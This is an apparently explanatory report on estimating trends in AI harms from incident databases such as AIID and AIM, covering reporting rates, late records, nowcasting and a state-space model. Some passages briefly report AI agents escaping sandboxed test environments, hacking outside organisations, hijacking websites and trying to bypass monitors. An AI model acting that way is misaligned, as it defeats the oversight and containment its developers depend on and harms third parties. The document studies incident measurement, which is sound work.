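# Estimating the true trend in AI harms from incident databases when reporting changes

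## What AI incident databases count

An AI incident database is a public collection of cases in which an AI system harmed someone or came close to it. Two of the best known are the AI Incident Database (AIID) and the AI Incidents and Hazards Monitor (AIM). AIID opened in 2020 and relies on outside contributors and human editors. The Organisation for Economic Co-operation and Development (OECD) runs AIM, which gathers cases automatically from the news. Both databases hold only cases that somebody noticed and wrote about, so the trend in actual harms has to be estimated from an incomplete count. Statistical tools for such counts include hierarchical Bayesian state-space models, which estimate both the total number of harms and the share that is recorded.

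The number of recorded incidents is rising quickly. The *AI Index Report 2026* (2026), a yearly survey of the field by Stanford University's Institute for Human-Centered AI, gives 362 AIID incidents for 2025, up 55% from 233 for 2024. The yearly number had stayed under 100 until 2022. AIM reached a monthly peak of 435 incidents in January 2026, with a six-month average of 326. News articles present such figures to the public as evidence about harm. Booth (2026) wrote in TIME that AI's potential to cause harm had become clearer, and cited a 50% yearly rise in AIID incidents from 2022 to 2024.

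A rise in recorded AI incidents may well mean more harm, but it may also mean that more people use AI or that more people watch for its failures. Distinguishing these explanations requires knowing what a single database entry represents.

### How the AIID builds a record

The AIID depends on people submitting reports. Mengesha, Owen and colleagues (2026) counted 5,866 submissions in *A Pragmatic Classification Framework for AI Incident Monitoring*, 4,932 of them from 123 named contributors. Most submissions were news articles. Most contributors submitted what they happened to read, though some also used searches and keyword alerts.

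An editor then decides whether the material describes an incident. Under the *Editorial and Research Guide for the AI Incident Database* (Atherton and McGregor, 2026), the source must describe a specific event and an identifiable AI system. Somebody or something must have suffered harm or near harm that probably would not have happened in much the same way without that system, and at least one source must support the story. Near harm requires that something outside the system stopped the damage. A robot that behaves dangerously until a worker cuts the power qualifies, while a robot that detects its own fault and shuts down usually does not. Editors record what sources allege and do not investigate it themselves.

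An *event* is a harm or near harm involving an AI system, whether or not anyone records it. An *incident* is an event that a database has entered as one record. A *report* is a news article, filing or post about an incident, and one incident may have many. The AIID adds a second newspaper's story about a collision, a later lawsuit and a regulator's inquiry to the collision's existing record, so heavy coverage of one case increases the number of reports but not the number of incidents.

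The rule works well for a car crash but less well for harms that repeat or spread. Editors may enter a coordinated campaign as one incident and give a separate record to any part with its own victim, date or consequence, but Atherton and McGregor advise against a record for every post, image or target. Incidents therefore vary enormously in size, though each adds one to the year's count. *AI Incident Roundup* (Atherton, 2026) lists 148 records for May to July 2026. One concerns a single extortion attempt, in which a purportedly AI-generated voice impersonated a man's daughter. Another concerns the chat platform Discord, whose automated moderation reportedly banned more than 8,000 users over harmless images.

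*Lessons for Editors of AI Incidents from the AI Incident Database* (Paeth, Atherton and colleagues, 2024) discusses a harder case, the Dutch childcare benefits scandal, in which the authorities wrongly accused families of fraud, partly because of a discriminatory algorithm. The AIID records the scandal as one incident, but an editor could equally treat the harm to each family as a separate incident. It is also unclear when the algorithm entered the process or when the harm ended, which makes the case hard to place in a yearly series.

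The number of records in an incident database can grow at a very different rate from the number of harms they describe. Mengesha and colleagues used a language model to search the AIID for cases in which AI chatbots had encouraged, or failed to discourage, suicide or self-harm. The search found two records for 2024, which described harm to two people, and twelve for 2025, which represented between 10,014 and 110,025 harms. Nearly all of the increase in harms came from two records, one based on an OpenAI statement about how many of its users show signs of suicidal thinking and the other on an assessment of harmful chatbot personas across several platforms. Records therefore grew sixfold and harms at least five-thousandfold, and neither figure is a usable measure of what changed between the two years.

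### How AIM builds a record

AIM starts from much more text. According to OECD's *Overview and methodology of the AI Incidents and Hazards Monitor*, a news platform called Event Registry processes more than 150,000 articles a day and groups articles about the same event into clusters. AIM takes the clusters with AI-related tags, about a thousand a day. A small language model discards those that look irrelevant, and a larger one sorts the rest into incidents, hazards and unrelated stories. The models then classify the individual articles in each cluster, and the cluster gets the most common label. The software then finds the ten existing entries whose summaries are most similar to the new case's, and a language model assesses whether the new case belongs with any of them.

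The OECD defines an incident as an event in which the development, use or malfunction of an AI system leads, directly or indirectly, to actual harm to health, critical infrastructure, legally protected rights, property, communities or the environment. A hazard is an event that could plausibly lead to such harm. The AIID records a near miss as an incident, but AIM would most likely class it as a hazard, and the peak of 435 excludes hazards. The two series therefore use different definitions, apart from any difference in their sources.

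The databases also differ in how often the same event appears more than once. AIM collects articles about a case for four days, and the OECD warns that later articles are likely to end up as a separate case. This matters for lawsuits and trials, which come months or years after the harm. Mengesha and colleagues also searched AIM for their self-harm question, for the United States only, and found 77 matching entries for 2025. After they removed duplicates and stories about general patterns, three cases remained. For 2024, eight entries shrank to one. When they compared the databases, AIM held 9,218 incidents and 5,312 hazards, and the AIID held 1,460 incidents. Some of that gap must be repetition, though AIM's multilingual sources also cover more ground. They still consider a database with duplicates a reasonable lower bound for most kinds of harm, because so much harm never becomes news.

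### Why the total for 2024 is no longer 233

The AIID dates an incident by when the harm happened and uses a filing or publication date only when the sources do not establish that. Its yearly series begins in 2012, eight years before the database opened. Editors keep adding old cases, so the totals for past years keep growing.

The figure of 233 incidents for 2024 is old. *Number of reported AI incidents, 2012-2024* (Wanyoike, 2025), an infographic in the Kenyan newspaper The Star, took it from the 2025 edition of the AI Index, and the 2026 edition repeats it. The database has since added more records for 2024. Of the 148 additions in Atherton's roundup, four are dated 2024 and 41 are dated 2025. The AI Incident Database (2026) roundup for the previous three months includes three Croatian deepfake cases from August to October 2024. In September 2026 the database's front page, *Welcome to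 the Artificial Intelligence Incident Database*, showed a new record for an October 2024 knife attack in Zürich, which the attacker had reportedly planned with ChatGPT. These eight records bring the 2024 count to 241, unless editors have merged or deleted others, and additions made during 2025 would raise the total further.

The 2025 count is no more certain. Stanford HAI gives 362 incidents, while TechRound reported a count of 346 by the news site Cybernews. But the published comparison between 2024 and 2025 is fairer than it looks in one respect, because each year's count comes from the AI Index edition published the following April, so both years had about the same time to collect late entries. Comparing the two years in the database as it stands today understates the growth, because 2024 has had an extra twelve months of late entries.

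### Three factors behind one count

Mengesha and colleagues name three things that a raw count mixes together: how readily people observe and report harms, how much AI is in use, and how often a given amount of use leads to harm. Written as an equation for a period *t*, such as a year:

expected y_t = E_t × λ_t × p_t

The *exposure* E_t is the amount of AI use in period t that could lead to the harm, such as miles driven or conversations held. The *harm rate* λ_t is the expected number of events per unit of exposure. The *true count* N_t is the number of events that happened, and its expected value is E_t × λ_t. The *reporting rate* p_t is the probability that an event in the period is recorded in the database, and the *recorded count* y_t is the number of incidents in the database for that period.

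The equation gives an expected value because chance plays a part. If AI systems handle millions of requests and each has a tiny, independent probability of causing harm, the number of harms in a year follows, very nearly, a Poisson distribution. It has a single parameter, the mean μ, and the probability of exactly n events is

P(n) = μ^n × e^(−μ) / n!

The variance of a Poisson count equals its mean, so small counts vary widely relative to their size. With a mean of 5, about 95% of years have between 1 and 10 events. With a mean of 31, the range is about 20 to 42. If true counts are Poisson and each event independently has probability p_t of entering the database, the recorded counts are also Poisson, with mean E_t × λ_t × p_t.

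The equation assumes one record per event. Duplicates, as in AIM, raise y_t, and records that group thousands of victims together lower it, so an analyst has to clean the records or define what counts as an event before interpreting the equation. Harms also cluster more than a Poisson distribution allows, for instance when one faulty update affects many users on the same day.

For example, the factors would combine if use of an AI product doubled every year while the product became safer and the press became more attentive.

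| Year | Exposure (million uses) | Harm rate (per million uses) | Expected true count | Reporting rate | Expected recorded count |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| 1 | 1 | 100 | 100 | 5% | 5 |
| 2 | 2 | 80 | 160 | 8% | 13 |
| 3 | 4 | 64 | 256 | 12% | 31 |

From the first year to the third, exposure grows by a factor of 4, the harm rate per use falls by 36%, and the reporting rate grows by a factor of 2.4. True harms therefore grow by a factor of 2.6 (4 × 0.64), while recorded harms grow by a factor of 6.1 (4 × 0.64 × 2.4).

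Which of these is "the trend" depends on who is asking. Editors planning their workload need the number of recorded incidents. Hospitals, courts and people who help victims need total harms, since that is the burden they face. A regulator or buyer who wants to know whether the product is getting safer needs harm per use. In the example, harm per use moves in the opposite direction from recorded incidents and total harms, and a headline saying harm rose sixfold would mislead both the hospital and the regulator.

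The same arithmetic applies to the AIID's one-year rise from 233 to 362, a factor of 1.55. If the relevant use of AI doubled and the reporting rate held steady, the harm rate per use fell by 22%. If use and the reporting rate each rose by 25%, the harm rate hardly changed. If neither changed, the harm rate rose by 55%. The counts are consistent with all three cases, though changes in law, press attention and editorial practice make a constant reporting rate a doubtful assumption.

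### The missing denominator

Turning a count of harms into a rate requires a measure of exposure, such as passenger miles in aviation. Air travel deaths per passenger mile have fallen 81-fold since 1970, according to the AI Incident Database's explanation of its inclusion criteria. For most uses of AI, no comparable measure of exposure exists. *The Denominator Problem in AI Governance* (Santoro, 2026) calls this the most important unsolved measurement problem in the field. It makes an exception for autonomous vehicles, where companies and regulators count miles.

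The denominator is hard to establish, partly because data are missing and partly because nobody has settled what to count. For deepfakes, Santoro asks whether it should be the synthetic files people generate, the people who see them, or the settings in which a deepfake could do damage. In hiring, an estimated 99% of Fortune 500 companies use software to track applicants, but no one knows how many hiring decisions AI shapes, because employers don't have to disclose it. In a hospital, the denominator could be every model output, every decision in which a clinician responded to one, or every patient encounter in which an AI system was active. A single hospital stay can trigger hundreds of outputs, so the same injuries give a much lower rate per output than per patient encounter.

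The choice of unit can change the trend in harm per use, although total harm stays the same because a larger E_t comes with a smaller λ_t. For example, if hospitals start running ten times as many background predictions on each patient, harm per prediction may fall sharply even though patients are no safer.

Another possible denominator is the total volume of AI news. On AIM's website, the OECD notes that AI incidents have fallen as a share of all AI news, even though they seem to draw more media attention. That share partly reflects what journalists choose to cover. It would track harm per use only if AI news grew in step with AI use, which is a strong assumption because product launches, share prices and elections also generate AI stories.

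When no one publishes exposure data, an analyst can sometimes estimate exposure from other figures. Mengesha and colleagues needed the number of conversations in which US users sought support about suicide or self-harm. They combined ChatGPT's weekly user numbers, its share of web traffic among AI platforms, the share of its users in the United States, and OpenAI's figure that about 0.15% of weekly users have conversations with explicit signs of suicidal planning or intent. This gave roughly 4 million conversations in 2024 and 12 million in 2025. Their estimate of the conversations in which the chatbot responded badly rose from 2.4 million to 4 million. By these estimates, total harm rose by two thirds while harm per conversation fell from about 60% to 33%, as in the invented example. The fall depends heavily on OpenAI's own measurements of how often its models gave undesired answers, which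 Mengesha and colleagues also applied to every other chatbot.

An estimate made this way is uncertain, and Bayesian statistics can carry that uncertainty through the calculation. The analyst starts with a *prior*, a probability distribution for the unknown quantity before seeing the data. The data then shift probability towards the values that make them most likely, and the result is the *posterior*. In the second year of the example, suppose the analyst knows the harm rate and the reporting rate but considers exposures of 2 million and 4 million uses equally likely. The expected recorded counts are then 12.8 and 25.6. If the database holds 16 incidents, the Poisson formula makes that count about 5.5 times as probable under the lower exposure as under the higher one, so the probability of 2 million uses rises from a prior of 50% to a posterior of 85%. Sixteen records are this informative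 only because the analyst already knows the harm rate and the reporting rate.

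## Why the recorded share of harms changes over time

An event has to pass every one of several steps to be counted in an incident database. Someone must notice the harm and realise that an AI system was involved. That person must tell somebody else, and a news outlet, court or agency must publish an account. A contributor or search program must then find the account, and an editor or classifier must determine that the event meets the database's definition of an incident.

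The reporting rate is the product of the probabilities of these steps:

p_t = n_t × a_t × d_t × m_t × c_t × s_t

For an event in period t, n_t is the probability that someone notices it, a_t that they attribute it to AI, d_t that they disclose it, m_t that someone publishes it, c_t that the database's contributors or software capture it, and s_t that it falls within scope. Each probability applies only to events that have passed the earlier steps, so multiplying them gives the probability that the event is recorded, even when the steps influence each other. Mengesha and colleagues describe a similar funnel that adds a filter for whether anyone makes a lasting record of the harm.

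With invented probabilities, 1,000 events shrink to 12 incidents:

| Step | Probability | Events remaining |
|---|---|---|
| Someone notices the harm | 60% | 600 |
| They attribute it to AI | 50% | 300 |
| They tell someone | 50% | 150 |
| A news outlet, court or agency publishes it | 20% | 30 |
| A contributor or program finds the account | 50% | 15 |
| It meets the definition | 80% | 12 |

The reporting rate here is 1.2%. If journalists published 40% of the cases they hear about instead of 20%, the recorded count would double to 24 with no change in harm. A proportional change at any step changes the whole rate by the same proportion, and small changes at several steps compound. If each of the six probabilities rose by 7.6%, the recorded count would rise by 55%, the same as the AIID's published growth from 2024 to 2025.

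The reporting rate is also an average across different kinds of harm, so it changes when the mix of harms changes. Mengesha and colleagues expect databases to record sudden, dramatic harms to articulate English-speaking victims, and to miss slow and diffuse ones, such as a credit-scoring model that penalises certain postcodes in a country where few people speak English. Suppose a database records 50% of robotaxi collisions and 1% of unfair credit decisions. If collisions rise from 10% to 20% of these events, the overall reporting rate rises from 5.9% to 10.8%, even though the rate for each kind of harm stays the same.

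### Noticing the harm and tracing it to AI

A company can overlook what its own AI system did. In 2026, after an OpenAI security incident became public, Anthropic searched more than 141,000 of its own test runs for signs that its models had reached the internet from supposedly sealed environments. According to PBS's *Anthropic says its AI models hacked 3 organizations during testing*, the review found three incidents, the earliest from April. News of the OpenAI incident had prompted the search, which made Anthropic more likely to notice events that were already months old.

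Automated monitoring catches only some failures. *Open Problems in AI Incident Governance* (Sidhu, Scholefield and colleagues, 2026) cites a study of generative AI cloud services in which people, not automated monitors, reported 38.3% of incidents. Better monitors would therefore raise the number of known failures even if the services were just as reliable. *Underwriting the Agent Economy* (2026), a proposal for insuring AI agents, identifies this problem in the figures that OpenAI and Anthropic disclose. Those figures depend on how much each company invests in detection and on criteria that may change. They also include harms the companies prevented, for example by banning an account.

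Victims may notice a harm without knowing that AI was involved. Someone who loses money to a cloned voice may report it as an ordinary telephone scam, and a rejected job applicant may never learn that software scored their application. Published stories are also often vague about the technology. *What the Numbers Show About AI's Harms* (Booth, 2026) reports that more than a third of AIID incidents since 2023 involve an unknown developer. AIID editor Daniel Atherton told Booth that coverage of scams on Facebook or Instagram implicates Meta but does not identify the tools used to make them.

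Those incidents still qualified, because the AIID requires evidence of an AI system but not its maker's name. Attribution to AI could become more common as more people hear of deepfakes and are quicker to suspect them, or less common as deepfakes improve and become harder to recognise.

### What companies know but do not publish

Mills (2026) reported in *Scoop*, a September 2026 Axios article, that OpenAI, Anthropic and security researchers were investigating tens of thousands of episodes in which advanced models had taken problematic steps. Models had escaped sandboxes (closed test environments), hijacked websites and tried to bypass monitors. The unnamed people who described the episodes to Mills said many were not yet public.

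Many of these episodes may not qualify for the AIID. Most caused no known real-world harm, and some came from tests meant to provoke misbehaviour. The AIID's editorial guide normally excludes failures that stay inside testing. Companies also run hundreds of thousands of tests, so even a low failure rate produces many episodes. Disclosure could still add enough records to obscure the trend. If 1% of 30,000 such episodes qualified and became public, they would add 300 records, compared with 362 in the published count for 2025.

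The public record of misbehaving AI agents depends heavily on what a few companies publish. *Documented AI Agent Incidents*, a list by the evaluation organisation METR, includes 24 incidents from public sources and two that companies shared anonymously. Of the 24, 21 come from Anthropic's system cards, the documents that accompany its new models, and three come from an OpenAI blog post. If Anthropic wrote shorter system cards, the list would shrink regardless of how its agents behaved, and a company that published nothing would appear to have had no incidents.

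McGregor (2026), in *Notes for the Growing AI Safety Ecosystem*, argues that the law gives companies a reason not to disclose incidents. McGregor, who founded the AIID, had hoped that companies would pool their incident data. But a claim for damages requires a harm, and an incident record describes a harm in writing. Opposing lawyers may be able to obtain that record in a lawsuit. The risk has grown as courts have extended product liability to software. In March 2026 a jury found Meta and Google liable in a trial over social media addiction, with roughly two thousand similar lawsuits pending. Companies therefore have good reason not to record failures that they are best placed to explain.

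McGregor adds that many companies do collect what he calls incident analogues, such as user complaints, bug reports and flagged model flaws. Outside researchers rarely see these records. The argument is based on incentives and McGregor's experience of the field, and nobody has measured how many records liability suppresses.

Growing liability could either raise or lower the recorded count. More lawsuits may make companies more secretive, but each lawsuit produces public filings that journalists and AIID contributors can find. So liability could lower d_t for harms that only the company knows about and raise m_t for harms with a victim willing to sue.

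Other industries have found ways to reduce the fear of reporting. Wei and Heim (2025), in *Designing Incident Reporting Systems for Harms from General-Purpose AI*, reviewed nine safety-critical industries and found that a single system rarely serves both learning and punishment, since the prospect of a fine deters voluntary reports. They also stress the value of multiple sources. One study estimated that 91% of collisions between aircraft and wildlife were reported to the US Federal Aviation Administration, with at least ten other systems supplementing the main one. Unlike bird strikes, however, AI failures are often someone's fault, so people may be less willing to report them.

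### Legal duties to report

Laws can change the reporting rate abruptly on the day they take effect. The main duties in the European Union, California and New York cover severe events and send the reports to government offices. Sidhu and colleagues and Mengesha and colleagues set out who must report what:

| Law | Who reports | What they report | Deadline |
|---|---|---|---|
| EU AI Act, Article 73 | Providers and deployers of high-risk AI systems, to national authorities | Serious incidents: death or serious harm to health, serious and irreversible disruption of critical infrastructure, breaches of fundamental-rights obligations, serious harm to property or the environment | 2 days for critical infrastructure, 10 for a death, otherwise 15 |
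| EU AI Act, Article 55 | Providers of general-purpose models with systemic risk, to the EU AI Office | Serious incidents | Without undue delay |
| California SB 53 | Frontier developers, to the state Office of Emergency Services | Critical safety incidents: death or injury from tampering with or theft of model weights, or from loss of control; harm from a catastrophic risk; some dangerous deception of the developer | 15 days, or 24 hours to an appropriate authority if death or serious injury is imminent |
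| New York RAISE Act | Large frontier developers | Critical safety incidents, as California defines them | 72 hours |

These duties start at different times. Article 55 has applied since August 2025 and SB 53 since January 2026, while RAISE takes effect on January 1, 2027. The EU set August 2026 as the start for Article 73, but in November 2025 the European Commission proposed postponing the rules that determine which systems are high-risk. That would also delay Article 73 reports, which depend on those rules. *New York RAISE Act* (The Paypers, 2026), an article on a payments news site, gives the 72-hour deadline and lists a similar Illinois law, SB 315, which also takes effect at the start of 2027.

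Mengesha and colleagues knew of no other jurisdiction with AI-specific reporting duties as of May 2026. Wei and Heim also count China, where a 2023 regulation requires generative AI providers to report illegal content their systems produce to the government, whether or not it harms anyone.

None of these laws yet provides a public series of counts. EU authorities have no mandate to combine or publish the reports, and neither California nor New York requires public disclosure of individual reports, but SB 53 directs the Office of Emergency Services to produce an anonymised summary each year from January 2027. H.R. 9333, a bill introduced in the US Congress in June 2026, would seek a path to federal reporting of a much broader range of problems, including accidents, near misses and vulnerabilities.

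Even full publication would leave most of the AIID's subject matter uncovered. In Atherton's roundup for May to July 2026, 83 of the 148 new records concern scams, political influence operations, sexual imagery or errors in legal and other formal documents. Few of these would meet California's definition. The laws may still affect the databases indirectly, because companies that must report serious failures have to look for them, and some reports will reach the press. If so, records could rise in 2027 because New York and Illinois changed the rules, and an analyst comparing 2026 with 2027 might mistake this for an increase in harm.

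### From a published story to a database record

Atherton told Booth that the rise in AIID incidents partly reflects closer media scrutiny of AI. *Underwriting the Agent Economy* explains that public attention tends to grow along with AI use, so more coverage can be mistaken for more harm from that use. But as AI becomes routine, journalists may lose interest in individual failures, and underreporting may grow. Analysts can partly track attention through measures such as search interest.

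An incident database can attract news coverage of the harms it records. *AI Incident Monitoring through a Public Health Lens* (Abraham, Chen et al., 2026) describes an AIID blog post declaring that deepfake-enabled fraud had become a default business model. Four days later, The Guardian reported that deepfake fraud was happening on an industrial scale, under a headline citing a "study". If such stories lead reporters to look for more deepfake fraud, the AIID will receive more cases of it.

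A published story enters the AIID only if someone submits it. Richards, Benn and Zilka (2025) estimate in *From Incidents to Insights* that contributors submit only a very small fraction of the incidents that appear in the media, almost all from English-language sources. The capture probability c_t could therefore rise a lot.

The recorded count also depends on very few people. Agarwal and Nene (2025), in *Advancing Trustworthy AI for Sustainable Development*, examined the 657 incidents in the AIID on May 5, 2024. Four named people had submitted about half of them, and one of the four, Atherton, had submitted 149 (23%). If nobody else had submitted Atherton's cases, the count would have been 23% lower. One new, equally active volunteer could raise it by almost as much.

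A single search can raise the number of records for a country, as it did for Kosovo in Atherton's roundup. Reports of AI-generated and manipulated media around the country's election led Atherton to look more closely at the local press and then work backwards through earlier coverage. At least 15 of the 148 new records concern Kosovo, six of them dated 2025. A country with as many fake political videos but no such search would have few records or none. Atherton warns against using clusters like this to measure how often harm occurred, since they partly reflect what the editors researched during those months.

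Editors' time also limits how many harms a database records. One editor told the AI Incident Database that finding out when a harm first occurred and who developed the system can take a long time. Complete submissions reduce that work, but when many incomplete ones arrive at once, editors have to delay some cases or spend less time searching for other cases.

Automated collection relies less on volunteers, but it can only find what someone has published. In the invented example, perfect capture would raise the recorded count from 12 to only 24, because the other events never reached the news. Automation also introduces breaks in the series. The share of articles that qualify can change suddenly when AIM's operators change the language model that sorts them or its instructions.

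### Changed definitions and wrong inclusions

The AIID has revised what counts as a record several times. McGregor, Paeth and Lam (2022) explain in *Indexing AI Risks with Incidents, Issues, and Variants* that by December 2022 the database had a backlog of submissions that did not meet its incident criteria. They introduced the category of *issue* for a harm that has not yet occurred or been detected. A *variant* is a separate event that involves the same AI system as a known incident and has similar causes and harms. Including variants can make a large difference to the count for a system that repeats the same mistake.

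The AIID's current guide (Atherton and McGregor, October 2026) clarifies that a misleading AI-generated political image does not qualify merely because it is political or offensive, and that editors should look for a documented harm. This could reduce the count, but the guide also allows separate records within a campaign, which could increase it. To compare years fairly, an analyst would have to apply one version of the rules to all of them.

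Some records do not belong in an incident database. The AIID accepts allegations, and later reporting may show that a supposed deepfake was an authentic recording or image, or that an accident had nothing to do with AI. Editors can then reclassify or remove the record. Agarwal and Nene also found a record in AIAAIC, a separate repository of AI incidents and controversies, that they judged not to meet the OECD's definition of an incident. It concerned scientific journals that published papers with AI-generated introductions.

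AIM makes such decisions automatically. Its record *OpenAI Investigates AI Agents Escaping Containment and Causing Security Breaches* (OECD, 2026) has an AI-generated summary and an automatic explanation of its label. The summary describes multiple cases of agents escaping containment, so this one record covers several events. Other AIM records, including some of the self-harm matches, describe no particular event.

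Wrong inclusions add a term to the equation for the recorded count:

expected y_t = E_t × λ_t × p_t + f_t

Here f_t is the expected number of records that do not describe a qualifying event. Suppose a database correctly records 12 events in each of two years, while wrongly included records rise from 3 to 9. The count grows from 15 to 21, or 40%, although neither harm nor the reporting rate has changed. Analysts can estimate f_t by checking a random sample of records against their sources. Estimating p_t is harder because the database has no records of the events it missed.

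### Late records and missing records

Some events are absent from the database only because their records have not yet arrived, and the delay can be about five years. Between May and July 2026, for example, the AIID added a wrongful arrest in Maryland from June 2021, which police had allegedly based on a facial recognition match. Abraham and colleagues found a mean delay of 170 days for autonomous-vehicle incidents.

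Because some incidents are recorded late, the latest period looks safer than it was. In May 2023, the cybersecurity company Surfshark (2023) noted that the AIID already had more than half as many incidents for that year as the 91 it had for 2022, and expected growth to continue. Using data from January 16, 2024, Surfshark later counted 54 incidents in the first quarter of 2023 and 33, 14 and 22 in the next three, and suggested that companies were starting to prevent incidents.

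Surfshark collected the data only 16 days after the fourth quarter ended, and its four quarterly counts add up to 123 incidents. The AI Index's 2025 edition put the 2024 total of 233 at 56.4% above the 2023 total, which implies about 149 for 2023. The 2023 count had therefore grown by about 26 incidents since Surfshark collected its data. Delay probably doesn't fully explain the apparent decline, because it should affect the latest quarter most, yet the third quarter had fewer incidents than the fourth.

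Statisticians correct for late records by *nowcasting*, which estimates how many records a recent period will have once the late ones arrive. They start with a table that sorts incidents by the month they occurred and the month they entered the database. The AIID publishes weekly snapshots, so an analyst can compare successive snapshots to find when each incident entered.

Suppose every record arrives within three months of the event, and the analyst looks at the database at the end of June:

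| Month of event | Entered same month | 1 month later | 2 months later | 3 months later | Recorded so far | Nowcast |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| January | 10 | 6 | 3 | 1 | 20 | 20 |
| February | 9 | 7 | 3 | 1 | 20 | 20 |
| March | 11 | 5 | 3 | 1 | 20 | 20 |
| April | 12 | 5 | 2 | – | 19 | 20 |
| May | 10 | 6 | – | – | 16 | 20 |
| June | 10 | – | – | – | 10 | 20 |

The empty cells are for months that haven't happened yet. January to March are complete, and of their 60 incidents, 30 were recorded in the month they happened, 18 a month later, 9 two months later and 3 three months later. So 50% of records arrive in the month of the incident, 80% by the end of the next month and 95% by the end of the month after that. Dividing each recent count by the matching percentage gives a nowcast of 20 incidents each for April (19 ÷ 0.95), May (16 ÷ 0.8) and June (10 ÷ 0.5). The nowcast is flat, although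 the recorded counts seem to halve between March and June.

The June estimate is much less certain than the April one. Even if the analyst knew that June's expected total was 20, the number of records still to come would vary, following a Poisson distribution with a mean of 10. June's final count would fall between 14 and 27 incidents about 95% of the time. A full nowcasting model gives a range like this, widened to allow for uncertainty about the delays.

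The correction assumes that records keep arriving at the same pace. If the AIID recruited more editors and entered 80% of June's incidents that month, the database would already hold 16 of the expected 20. Dividing 16 by the old 50% would give an estimate of 32, a false surge. A deliberate search of older coverage, like Atherton's for Kosovo, causes a different problem because it adds a batch of long-delayed records that are of little use for predicting future delays. Removals also break the simple method, which assumes that counts only grow.

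A missing record differs from a late one because it will never arrive. If F(k) is the share of eventual records that enter within k months of the event, the expected count for month t after k months, leaving wrong inclusions aside, is

E_t × λ_t × p_t × F(k)

Nowcasting divides by F(k), which corrects for delay but not for the reporting rate p_t. In the example, the 20 incidents a month could come from 100 events reported at a rate of 20% or 1,000 reported at a rate of 2%. Both would produce the same table, since it contains only events that somebody eventually recorded.

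A nowcast can also miss a trend in true events. If true events doubled from 100 in January to 200 in June while the reporting rate fell from 20% to 10%, the expected nowcast would be 20 in both months. More snapshots would improve the estimate of the delays, but they would not show that harm had doubled.

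## A state-space model of true events and recorded incidents

When harm doubles while the reporting rate halves, recorded counts stay flat. To model this, an analyst needs one equation for harm and another for reporting, as in a state-space model. The first equation describes how a hidden quantity, the state, changes from period to period, and the second describes how the observations depend on it. In a fisheries model, the state is the number of fish in the sea and the observations are the numbers that survey boats catch.

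In a state-space model of AI incidents, the harm rate λ_t and the reporting rate p_t are hidden, and the recorded count y_t is observed. The main parts of this model are familiar to ecologists and epidemiologists, but nobody appears to have published one fitted to AI incident data with a reporting rate that changes over time.

### Four equations

The first equation describes the harm rate:

log λ_t = log λ_{t−1} + δ + ε_t, with ε_t ~ Normal(0, σ_λ²)

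This is a random walk with drift. In each period the log of the harm rate changes by a constant δ, the drift, plus a random step ε_t with standard deviation σ_λ. Using logs keeps the harm rate positive and makes each step a percentage change. If the periods are quarters, δ is 0.05 and σ_λ is 0.1, the harm rate typically grows by about 5% a quarter, and in 95% of quarters the change is between a 14% drop and a 28% rise.

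The equation assumes that harm per use changes gradually. A product launch or a safety fix can change it overnight, and with a small σ_λ the model treats such a jump as almost impossible. An analyst who knows the date can add a separate term for the jump, or can use a distribution that allows occasional extreme values. Ecologists use such a distribution for errors in satellite tracking data (Auger-Méthé, Newman and colleagues, 2020, *A guide to state-space modeling of ecological time series*). Small steps also accumulate. After 16 quarters the random part has a standard deviation of 0.4, so the harm rate could be more than twice or less than half what the drift alone would give.

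The second equation turns the harm rate into a true count:

N_t ~ Poisson(E_t λ_t)

The analyst either treats the exposure E_t as known or gives it its own prior. An error in E_t mostly shifts the estimate of λ_t and hardly changes the estimated number of events.

The third equation links true events to the database:

y_t given N_t ~ Binomial(N_t, p_t)

Each event enters the database with probability p_t. The equation assumes that each recorded event has one record, and that recording one event doesn't affect the chance of recording another. Atherton's search for Kosovo cases broke the second assumption, because a few reports led to many more records. Some events can be more visible than others, since p_t can be an average across kinds of harm.

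The last part describes the reporting rate:

log(p_t / (1 − p_t)) = u_t + β x_t

u_t = u_{t−1} + ζ_t, with ζ_t ~ Normal(0, σ_p²)

The left side of the first line is the log-odds of p_t, which can take any value while p_t stays between 0 and 1. Adding 0.5 to the log-odds raises a reporting rate of 15% to 22.5%, but one of 90% only to 94%. The *effort proxy* x_t is a measurable series, such as search interest or staff hours, that stands in for reporting effort or visibility, and β is the strength of its effect. The random walk u_t covers changes in reporting that the proxy doesn't reflect.

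Auger-Méthé and colleagues describe a model of North Atlantic right whales in which the expected number of sightings depends on a known search effort for each zone and month. The equivalent for an incident database would be the hours that journalists, contributors and editors spend looking for AI harms. Those hours are harder to measure, so an analyst will usually need a proxy. A proxy misleads if it responds to harm itself, as when searches for "deepfake" rise because there are more deepfakes.

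If explanatory variables replace the two random walks in the harm and reporting equations, the model becomes Poisson-logistic regression, or "pogit". Stoner, Economou and Drummond (2019), in *A Hierarchical Framework for Correcting Under-Reporting in Count Data*, credit the approach to Winkelmann and Zimmermann (1993) and list later uses in economics, criminology, natural hazards and epidemiology. Pogit relates differences in counts to measured causes, and the random walks add changes over time that no measured variable explains. They therefore suit a database whose reporting depends on news fashions and a few volunteers.

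### Recorded and unrecorded events

The Poisson and binomial equations combine into a simpler form. Write μ for the expected number of events, E_t λ_t, and p for the reporting rate. The probability of k recorded and m unrecorded events is the Poisson probability of k + m events, multiplied by the binomial probability that exactly k of them enter the database:

P(k, m) = [e^(−μ) μ^(k+m) / (k+m)!] × [(k+m)! / (k! m!)] × p^k × (1−p)^m

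The two (k+m)! terms cancel. Since e^(−μ) equals e^(−μp) × e^(−μ(1−p)), the rest separates into two factors:

P(k, m) = [e^(−μp) (μp)^k / k!] × [e^(−μ(1−p)) (μ(1−p))^m / m!]

Each bracket is a Poisson formula. The numbers of recorded and unrecorded events are therefore independent and Poisson distributed, with means E_t λ_t p_t and E_t λ_t (1 − p_t) respectively, a result statisticians call Poisson thinning.

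With 200 expected events and a 15% reporting rate, the expected recorded count is 30. If the database holds 30 incidents, the number of unrecorded events has a mean of 170 and a standard deviation of √170, or about 13. The true count then has about a 95% chance of being between 175 and 226.

Because the recorded and unrecorded counts are independent, the mean number of unrecorded events would still be 170 if the database held 45 incidents, for an expected total of 215. Dividing 45 by 15% gives 300, but that ignores the analyst's prior knowledge that the expected number of events is 200, in which case the 15 extra records are due to chance.

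Analysts rarely know this much. If an analyst knows that the reporting rate is 15% but knows almost nothing in advance about the harm rate, the estimate from 30 records is still about 170 unrecorded events, but the standard deviation grows to about 34. Uncertainty about the reporting rate matters more. With the same 30 records, the estimate is 270 unrecorded events if the rate is 10% and 120 if it is 20%.

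### Noise and drift in the reporting rate

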